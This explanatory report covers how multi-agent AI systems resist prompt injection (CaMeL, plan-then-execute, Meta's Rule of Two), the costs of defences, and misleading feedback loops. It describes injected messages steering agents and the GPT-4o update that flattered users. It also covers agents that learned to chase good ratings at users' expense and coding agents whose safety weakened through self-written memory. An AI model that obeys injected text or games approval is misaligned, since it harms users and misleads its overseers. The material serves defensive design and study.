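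Prompt injection may never have a complete fix inside the model, so some designs assume that a model will sometimes obey a stranger and restrict what can happen next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build this into a system:

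| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get a wrong action chosen, by writing the request |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content that those actions use |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document alone and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that document |
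| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program for the task before the program handles untrusted data | Change the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier steps |

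Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager. If the assistant plans its actions before reading the calendar, a malicious calendar entry can't make it send a second email, but the entry can still change the text of the first.

#### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on the data. A planning model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts values from untrusted text, such as an address from an email. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the company's rules. It could, for example, block an attempt to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

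CaMeL's interpreter keeps its labels outside the quarantined model and attaches them to whatever that model returns. This avoids the problem, described earlier, that nobody can follow a label through a language model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a test set of agent tasks with planted attacks, while completing tasks about as well as an undefended agent.

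CaMeL can complement a sandbox, which restricts the systems an agent can reach. An agent in a sandbox that allows email could still send secrets in a plausible message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that several features of Python make CaMeL's plans hard to analyse in advance, which weakens any guarantee about where information can flow.

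A 2026 successor checks the plan before it runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would discover a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT instead works as follows:

1. It converts the plan into a map of every order in which the steps could happen.
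2. It labels each value by origin. A value that combines several sources gets the label of the least trusted one.
3. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, looks for any path that breaks a rule.
4. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval and try again.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring an agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. It treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Nikolaou and colleagues also keep CaMeL's checks during the run, because some facts only become known at that point.

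#### What a strict format can't stop

In the safest design for coding agents that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a formal description of each function, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. An injected command is unlikely to remain intact after this conversion, but the coding agent no longer sees the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

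A strict format also does little to stop unintentional errors. The research agent's false claim that a library function checks its input would fit into a yes-or-no field. The coding company therefore needs restricted formats to guard against injected commands and a separate check, such as running a test or consulting the original manual, to catch false claims.

#### The Rule of Two

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of these properties in one session:

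- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems, so the company filters the agent's inputs by author.

The coding company has to apply the rule to the whole path as well as to each agent. The writing agent can read private code and run programs, and the research agent's reports expose it to untrusted text, so it has all three properties. The company should therefore either restrict the format of the reports or require approval before the writing agent installs packages or opens network connections.

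Meta offers the rule as a design aid and gives no attack rates for it. It also warns that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes and that a person may approve a dangerous action without reviewing it.

### What security can cost in cooperation

Defences that make agents suspicious can also make them less useful. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After normal work had begun, they sent one agent a malicious message meant to make the team cause an explosion. They ran each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they measured how often agents accepted harmless but unusual requests.

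Two of the defences were instructions, and two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. The active versions also told or showed the agent how to stop the message from spreading:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
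| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but greatly reduced cooperation. In one version of GPT-4o, active instructions cut the acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. The vaccines caused no such drop on average. They described different attacks from the one in the test, which suggests that the agents had learned to refuse more than a single forbidden request.

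The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. Both kinds of instruction made GPT-3.5 less secure, and the passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which avoided an explosion in only half of its runs. These are old models and the attacks were simple, so a company should repeat the comparison on its own agents before choosing a vaccine.

Whether agents accept odd requests is also only a rough measure of teamwork. A run counts as safe under the security score even if the agents stopped talking to one another. A better test would record both whether the attack succeeded and whether the agents finished their work, as Xie and colleagues did when they counted usable products.

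### Proposals for an immune system

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader defence with six layers. At the bottom, hardware proves each agent's identity. The next three layers are isolation, fixed rules, and "vaccines" that an agent generates when it meets a new attack. A vaccine can be a rule, a small set of added weights, or an adjustment to the model's activations. The top two layers monitor messages between agents and distribute successful vaccines to the whole group.

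Shen and colleagues call this design a conceptual framework and have not yet run large-scale experiments on its main metrics, including how often it would block harmless actions. They suggest a limit of 1% to 5% for these false alarms. If the coding team took 1,000 harmless actions a day, that limit would allow the system to block 10 to 50 of them.

The proposal's outbreak model drops agents from its equations when their vaccine wears off instead of making them vulnerable again, so the total number of agents wrongly changes. Sharing vaccines also creates a new way for harm to spread, because one bad vaccine could reach every agent. The proposal relies on signatures to prevent this, but the LiteLLM attack showed that a compromised release process can sign malicious code.

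*AgentAntibody* (2026), a narrower system with a similar name, stores what it learns about past attacks and each user's boundaries without retraining the model. It is meant to catch actions that fit the task but that the user would not have wanted. In three test settings with four language models, it improved the combination of security and usefulness. These results support the idea of a defence that learns from use, but not the six-layer design.

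### Choosing defences

A small team should start with permissions because it has few enough paths to examine each one. The coding company can restrict the format of research reports, require approval for new packages, and have the reviewing agent check important claims against the manual. It should also name a safety lead and write a safety document. The lineage program in balanced mode would be most useful for notes entering the shared memory, because every agent reads them and they remain after the task ends.

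If a long pipeline has no loops to remove, the company should look at each handover between agents. Suppose an error starts with the first of ten agents, and each later agent reads only the previous agent's output and adopts an error in it with probability 0.92. The error then reaches the last agent about 47% of the time (0.92⁹). A single check that catches 80% of errors would reduce this to about 9%, and lowering the adoption probability to 0.8 at every handover would reduce it to about 13%.

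The single check looks slightly better here, but it misses errors that start after it, while better handovers help wherever an error begins. A pipeline should therefore have modest checks throughout and a strict one before any step the company can't undo. Catching a mistake early also saves work, since fewer agents will have built on it.

**Agents with different owners** need the strictest separation, because no company can inspect the whole system. Ko and colleagues note that privacy rules may prevent owners from sharing their logs, and that checking messages one at a time can miss a leak. For example, an outsider might ask a payroll agent for the highest salary in a department and a personnel agent for the name of that department's best-paid employee. Each answer seems harmless, but together they reveal one person's salary. Ko and colleagues suggest a filter that examines the whole conversation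 and hidden marks that identify which agent wrote each passage, but have not tested either.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf it acts. If the coding company connects its team to a supplier's agent, it should treat every message from that agent as untrusted and limit the agent's credentials to the current task. It should also record which of its decisions relied on those messages, so that it can find and reverse them if the supplier later reports a compromise.

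## Finding and breaking misleading feedback loops

The defences in the previous section work while a team is working on a task. They do less about an error that stays in a note, log or published page after the task ends and later returns as what looks like fresh evidence. This feedback loop is misleading because the system's own records seem to confirm the error. The EU's AI Act has a rule about such loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Some of the clearest evidence on how they work comes from software without a language model.

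### Decisions that choose their own data

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police patrols. Officers discover crime only where they go, so each decision also determines what data the software gets next. The simplest version of their model is an urn of coloured balls:

1. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in district A, and black balls for recorded crimes in district B.
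2. Each morning, the software draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to that district, and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely in either district. If it happens in A, the urn has two red balls and one black, so the officer now goes to A with probability 2/3. A second discovery in A raises this to 3/4, and a third to 4/5. The chance that the first three discoveries all come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and the chance for B is the same. The first three discoveries therefore all come from one district half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if patrols were sent by coin toss.

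More data doesn't correct the imbalance. When the crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Starting with more records makes the result less random but no more accurate. An urn that starts with 600 red balls and 300 black ones will stay close to two-thirds red, regardless of how the police collected those records.

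If the crime rates differ even slightly, the urn model eventually sends all patrols to the area with the higher rate. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the correct share for B is about 52%, but B ends up with 100%.

#### Correcting for where the police went

The correction discounts each record according to how often the police visit that district. After a discovery, the software draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. Suppose 90% of the balls are red, the colour for district A, and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. In 1,000 days, the officer visits A 900 times and finds 90 crimes, and visits B 100 times and finds 10. The software keeps about 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each.

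The same thing happens at any share p of red balls. If λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates in districts A and B, the chance of adding a red ball is p × λ_A × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so red and black balls are added in proportion to the true crime rates. A developer can instead keep every record and divide its weight by the probability of the visit that produced it. Both methods require some visits to every district, because no correction can recover data that nobody collected.

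Ensign and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on data from Oakland, California. By their estimates of drug crime, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn model eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near that share. Including crimes reported by residents also helped, because these enter the records wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of the patrols.

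In simulations, the predictions of PredPol, a commercial product, varied wildly from run to run. Correcting the input brought the predictions close to the true crime rates, though they were still noisy. The simulations assume that officers and residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. If residents of one district are less willing to call the police, this correction alone won't be enough.

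The coding company would create the same loop if it focused its inspections on the parts of its code where it had already found the most flaws. A warning sign is that the total keeps rising in one part while flaws found per inspection stay flat. The company should compare parts by flaws per inspection instead of totals, and choose perhaps one inspection in ten at random.

### Training on a model's own output

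When a model trains on text from an earlier model, it learns from a limited sample of what that model could have produced. Rare things may be missing from the sample, and the new model can't learn them. Over successive generations, this can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

The simplest case uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose variance measures how spread out its values are:

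1. Draw n values from a bell curve with variance σ², and fit a new curve using their average and their average squared distance from it.
2. The sample's own average lies nearer to the sampled values than the true average does, so the measured variance tends to be slightly too low. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ².
3. Draw n values from the new curve and fit again. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after t rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^t σ².

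With 100 values per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each time and halves in about 69 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, so most runs lose variety faster, and the median run halves its variance in about 34 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that individual runs are what matter, since a developer trains only one series of language models. In the recursive process it studied, the variety in a single run eventually vanishes with probability one.

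#### Replacing data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made the idea widely known. In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the output of the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the error rose, fell somewhat, and levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. But later generations began to write text that the original model would never have produced.

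Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments throw away the old data in every round, whereas real training sets usually grow. They compared the two practices in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replaces the last, the expected error after n rounds is

E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

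Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of input variables, and T the number of examples added per round. If the developer keeps the original data and adds each round's output to it, the error is instead

E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each round's data is added to the earlier data, the data from round i makes up 1/i of the training set at that point, so its noise adds only 1/i² times the starting value to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the squared error is 1.55 times its starting value, compared with ten times if each round's data replaces the earlier data.

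Experiments gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose from round to round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Replacing the data with a larger set of purely generated stories only slowed this rise, so the benefit of accumulation didn't come just from having more text. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

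The bound also assumes that the noise in each round is random, so that errors in different directions partly cancel. This matters a great deal to the coding company because its reviewing agent could approve the same insecure habit every time, pushing each new batch of data in one direction by an amount b. In the same regression model, the accumulated push after n rounds would then be b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is about 1.9b after ten rounds and 4.2b after a hundred, and grows without limit. Keeping the old data slows this error but doesn't stop it, so the company also has to check whether the new logs are correct.

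#### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over its definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

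This also explains much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which proves for a simplified model that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. *Strong Model Collapse* compares against a model trained on the same amount of purely real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound allows up to 64% more error than the first model had, so both results are compatible with a lasting increase in error.

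Later work has mostly looked for the conditions under which collapse happens. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, under certain standard statistical assumptions and with enough samples in each round. It also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train only on generated data and remain stable, as long as the model that generated that data learns from stable sources. In a small test in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real.

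*It's All Training* (2026) trained models entirely on generated text. The passages that taught facts drew on a fixed set of sources, mainly 58,698 Wikipedia articles, while the arithmetic problems came from templates and the creative writing had no source text. A model with 600 million parameters scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents, even after those models had received extra training in answering questions. It scored lower than comparable public models on tests of broad web knowledge. The generator needed deliberate variety because a single large model kept producing similar questions even with rotating instructions. The experiment covered one round of training from a fixed set of sources, so it doesn't show what would happen if the new models wrote the next training set.

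On balance, the evidence now suggests that developers can avoid runaway collapse by keeping real data or tying generated text to it. Rare knowledge may still be lost, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider the more realistic threat. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. None of these experiments followed models of commercial size through many generations.

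For the coding company, one warning sign would be worse results on rare tasks, such as repairs in an old programming language, while average scores stay steady. Another would be a shrinking range of libraries and coding styles. The company should keep its human-written code and earlier logs in every training set, and report results on rare tasks separately.

### User approval as a training signal

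A company can also train a model on what users say they like, but people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

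OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each of which scores answers differently. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed.

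Several checks failed to stop the release:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Generally good | None of those required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win |
| Safety evaluations | Did not block the release | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
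| Hands-on expert testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave the user trial more weight |

The user trial looked like independent evidence but relied on much the same signal as the training. The expert testers were the only source outside that loop to raise a concern, and OpenAI overruled them. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

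OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By 27 April, something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to take testers' impressions seriously even when the metrics look good.

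The warning sign of this kind of loop is that approval rises while a measure that users can't influence stays flat or gets worse. At the coding company, developers might approve code quickly because the agent describes it with confidence. The company could compare the developers' ratings with the number of faults found in that code three months later, and train the agent on the fault counts as well.

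Ordinary, sincere approval from users was enough to drive this loop in GPT-4o, but hostile users can exploit it much faster. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which turned profane within a day of its release in 2016, used replies from Twitter users to refine how it talked, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*.

### Agents that read their own traces

An agent can get caught in a feedback loop without its model being retrained, because it may read its own earlier work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a customer-service agent that began offering refunds nobody had asked for because its memory linked refunds with good ratings. They gave seven leading models similar histories, written by hand, in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings before, even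 though it harmed the user or the business. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

#### Saved examples

Many agents store finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, including its mistakes. If the agent saves the new answer too, later tasks can copy the mistake from either answer.

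They tested four ways of managing memory, using agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. The table gives each agent's success rate:

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
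| Tasks that an AI judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, while strict checking made memory very useful. The AI judge helped a lot with hospital records, but the driving agent that relied on it did worse than one with a fixed memory. A company therefore needs to test its judge on its own tasks. The results with strict checking are a best case, because a company seldom knows the right answer to every task its agents have finished.

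#### Self-written rules

Instead of whole examples, an agent may store rules that it has drawn from them, such as "this function checks its input". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, explain how a false rule can outlast its own deletion:

1. The agent reads the rule and acts on it.
2. The system saves a record of those actions.
3. Someone deletes the rule but leaves the record.
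4. The agent later looks for lessons in the record and writes the same rule again.

They propose that agents keep records of what happened but write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. With Meta's Llama-4-Scout model on simulated household tasks, an agent that discarded its guidance succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for one that stored it. In the other three comparisons, discarding helped by 3 to 12 percentage points.

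Averaged over nine combinations of model and test, the agent that discarded its guidance succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for one that retrieved only raw records and 49.0% for one that retrieved only stored rules. A basic agent without such a memory averaged 40.6%, so stored rules were usually better than no memory. The evidence that errors regenerate is weaker than these comparisons because it rests on statistical links between older and newer rules. Errors could also return after the agent discards its guidance, since the saved records may still contain actions that bad guidance caused.

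Memory can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent write strategies for itself during three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Models that retrained on tasks they had generated also became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. Testing an agent only before release would miss these declines, so the company should repeat its safety tests with the agent's current memory loaded.

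#### Search results

The web can serve as a shared memory that nobody controls. An agent that searches it may bring pages written by a language model into its context. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) used a detector of generated text to classify pages cited by ChatGPT. The detector flagged 38.9% of the pages in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

Druck and Smith then simulated what happens when a model finds its own writing among its sources. They asked a model the same question ten times, turned one of its answers into an online article, and replaced one of the pages the model had used with that article. Then they repeated the process. In one run, they asked who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were. At first, the ten answers named different people, but after five rounds they all named exactly the same ones.

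Across 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with essentially the same answers. Among questions that compared people, products or places, adding one generated article to the sources raised the share with uniform answers from 3% to 22.8%, close to the 28.7% reached when generated articles replaced every source. The models cited their own articles more often than other pages, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in quality. Without generated articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

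These simulations add no new human-written pages, which probably makes collapse more likely than on the real web. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing company with a commercial interest in how AI systems choose their sources. Uniform answers can be correct, but different runs of the same question settled on different names, so agreement among the ten answers did not show that the choice was well supported.

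Measuring accuracy may not reveal this loop. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 generated articles per question. By the end, generated articles made up 67% of the available pages and about 80% of the top ten results. With a standard keyword search, they made up 87% of the sources cited in the answers. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 68.2% to 67.7%.

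This was reasonable because the articles summarised the original pages and were correct more often than those pages were. The danger is that the answers come to depend on copies. If the original manual changes or turns out to be wrong, the copies stay the same and may hide the correction. Yu and colleagues therefore measure the share of generated pages among all available pages, the pages that search returns, and the pages that the answer cites. A share that grows from one stage to the next is a warning sign. The coding company could respond by requiring its research agent to check each important claim against the official manual, and by excluding pages that its own agents wrote.

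### Finding a loop and breaking it

The map of the system already marks the return paths. The company now has to find out which of them mislead, and be able to cut them:

1. Follow each return path all the way round, including parts outside the company. If agents write public documentation that the research agent can later find, the path runs through the web.
2. Tag every generated note, log and page when the system creates it. The tag should give the model version and list the notes the agent had read, so that the company can find everything that followed from a false one. Recognising generated text afterwards is much harder, and *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that earlier studies of model collapse offered no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains it.
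3. Set aside a source of evidence that the system can't influence, and keep it out of the agents' memory and training data.
4. Compare the system with that source on a fixed schedule, and before every retraining.
5. Save a restore point before each change. It should include the model, the memory, the search index and the training data, because an old model with a polluted memory may soon repeat the same errors.

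The right outside source depends on the path:

| Return path in the coding company | Source the system can't influence |
|---|---|
| Past findings decide where to inspect | Inspections of randomly chosen code |
| Logs enter retraining | Human-written repairs that the company keeps out of training |
| Developers' ratings enter retraining | Faults found later by engineers who haven't seen the ratings |
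| Agents retrieve shared notes | Official manuals and the results of running the code |
| Agents find their own pages on the web | A saved collection of pages from before the agents began publishing |

Suppose the reviewing agent approves 95% of new code in both January and June. Each month, engineers who can't see its comments examine 400 randomly chosen approved changes. They find serious faults in 16 of them (4%) in January and 36 (9%) in June. Someone watching only the approval rate would miss this rise. With samples of 400, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but with samples of 100, a rise from 4 faulty changes to 9 could easily be.

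A loop may not have caused the rise, since the work in June may have been harder. To find out, the company can give the June tasks to a copy of the January system, with the January model and memory. If the copy makes about as many faults as the current system, the tasks have probably become harder. If it makes far fewer, something that changed since January caused the rise. The company can then find the path responsible by restoring one part at a time, for example by running the current model with the January memory.

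Once the company has found the path, it should block that path before cleaning up. If shared notes are the cause, it should stop the agents from writing new ones, restore the last good memory, and use the tags to remove affected logs from the next training set. If it deleted only the false note, an agent could write the note again from the remaining records.

### When a loop corrects errors

Not every loop misleads, and a company that cut them all would lose the ability to learn from its work. The effect of a loop depends largely on what its check lets through. If a share w of an agent's new work is wrong, and the check passes a share f of the wrong work and a share r of the right work, then the wrong share of what the system keeps is

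w′ = wf / (wf + (1 − w)r)

Suppose 30% of a system's work is wrong and a check passes 90% of the right work. If the check passes only 20% of the wrong work, errors make up about 9% of what the system keeps. If it passes 90% of the wrong work too, perhaps because the reviewing agent has read the same mistaken report, the share stays at 30%. A check based on approval can raise the share of errors if pleasing mistakes are approved more often than correct work. If it passes 90% of the wrong work and only 70% of the right work, the share rises to about 36%.

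A loop therefore tends to correct errors when its check accepts right work more readily than wrong work and relies on evidence the system didn't produce. The check also has to keep working as the agents change, because an agent may learn to pass a fixed set of tests with code that is still insecure. The coding company can estimate f and r by giving the reviewing agent a few hundred changes that engineers have already judged, and should repeat this after every retraining. The company's logs are fit for training only if f is well below r. Running the code in a test is a more promising way to lower f than having the same model review the change again.

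## Using several different models to mask one another's flaws

A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the writing agent will probably share many of its mistakes, so the coding company might want a differently built model to check the work. Wu's dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR) is an architecture based on this idea. It runs several versions of a component side by side and gives the right answer as long as most of them do. DHR fails when several versions go wrong in the same way at the same time, which is called a common-mode failure, so its value depends mostly on how often this happens.

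### How the architecture works

Suppose the company uses DHR to decide whether the writing agent may install a package. In the description by Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice*, the system would work like this:

1. **Pool.** The company keeps, say, six models that can all make this decision but differ in supplier, design or training data.
2. **Scheduler.** A program chooses three of the six to be online.
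3. **Input agent.** A simple program (not an AI agent) copies each request to all three.
4. **Parallel execution.** The three models answer without seeing one another's answers.
5. **Arbiter.** Another program compares the answers and releases the one with the most votes.
6. **Replacement.** The scheduler takes a model that disagreed offline and brings in another from the pool. It also swaps models from time to time when nothing seems wrong.

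With three versions online, the vote fails only if at least two are wrong together. With five, it takes three.

Engineers first proposed using a fixed set of dissimilar versions in the 1970s, for flight controllers. Wu objects that an attacker can study a fixed set and reuse whatever works. DHR changes the set so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. This approach is called "mimic defence" and is already used in some web servers and domain name servers.

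Fu and colleagues point out that although the members of each set may share few flaws, rotation still leaves a gap if the same flaw returns in set after set, because an attacker can keep using it. Their scheduler therefore also accounts for the previous set's flaws when choosing a replacement. In their simulations, this cut the chance of a successful attack to about a twelfth of that under the best earlier method.

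### Wu's case for it

Unlike most security tools, DHR can stop an attack without recognising it, because the arbiter only needs to detect that the versions disagree. Wu bases this on the "relatively correct axiom", which holds that everyone has shortcomings, but people who do the same task independently rarely make the same mistake. An attack on a flaw in one version should therefore produce an odd answer, which the other versions outvote. To succeed, the attacker has to make most of the versions give the same wrong answer at the same moment, while the set keeps changing. Wu considers this extremely unlikely, although he concedes that DHR can't prevent it completely.

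He compares the design to an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct it if noise damages it. According to one of his theorems, enough parallel versions can make the chance of error as small as the designer likes. But the theorem assumes random noise in channels without memory. A flaw that all the versions share is different because it damages every copy of the message in the same place.

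Replacement also works less well for learned models than for servers. Restoring a hacked server from a clean copy removes the intruder, but reloading a model from the same weights brings back the same backdoor. The scheduler would also remove a sound model for disagreeing if the other two online models had learned an insecure habit from the same tutorial. Over time, this could create another misleading feedback loop by filling the online set with models that share the mistake.

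### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three versions are each wrong 10% of the time, and a majority decides a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that half of each version's errors are common to all three:

1. On 5% of questions, all three are wrong together, and the vote fails.
2. On the other 95%, each version is wrong independently. Its total error rate is still 10%, so its rate on these questions is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.
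3. At least two versions are wrong on about 0.8% of these questions, which adds roughly another 0.8 percentage points.
4. The vote is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time.

Adding versions reduces only the independent part:

| Versions | Errors independent | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

With shared errors, no number of versions can bring the error rate below 5%. The next question is how many errors real versions share.

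### Separately written programs

Long before language models, software engineers tried redundancy through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment that did most to undermine the idea. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases. When all 27 were then run on a million random inputs, they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

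Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes enclose them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from different companies.

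Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131. However, one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173, so the vote's advantage over an ordinary program was much smaller than the gap between 387 and 131.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed an average of about 416 times each, and the worst failed 419 times. Majority voting reliably overruled one bad program, but it gave almost no protection when two of the three had made the common mistake.

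*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. The study kept only programs that had passed three basic tests. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for groups of three that voted on the answer and 91% for groups of five. Voting achieved 43% of the gain that independent errors would have given for groups of three, and 44% for groups of five. When all five programs came from the same model, it achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

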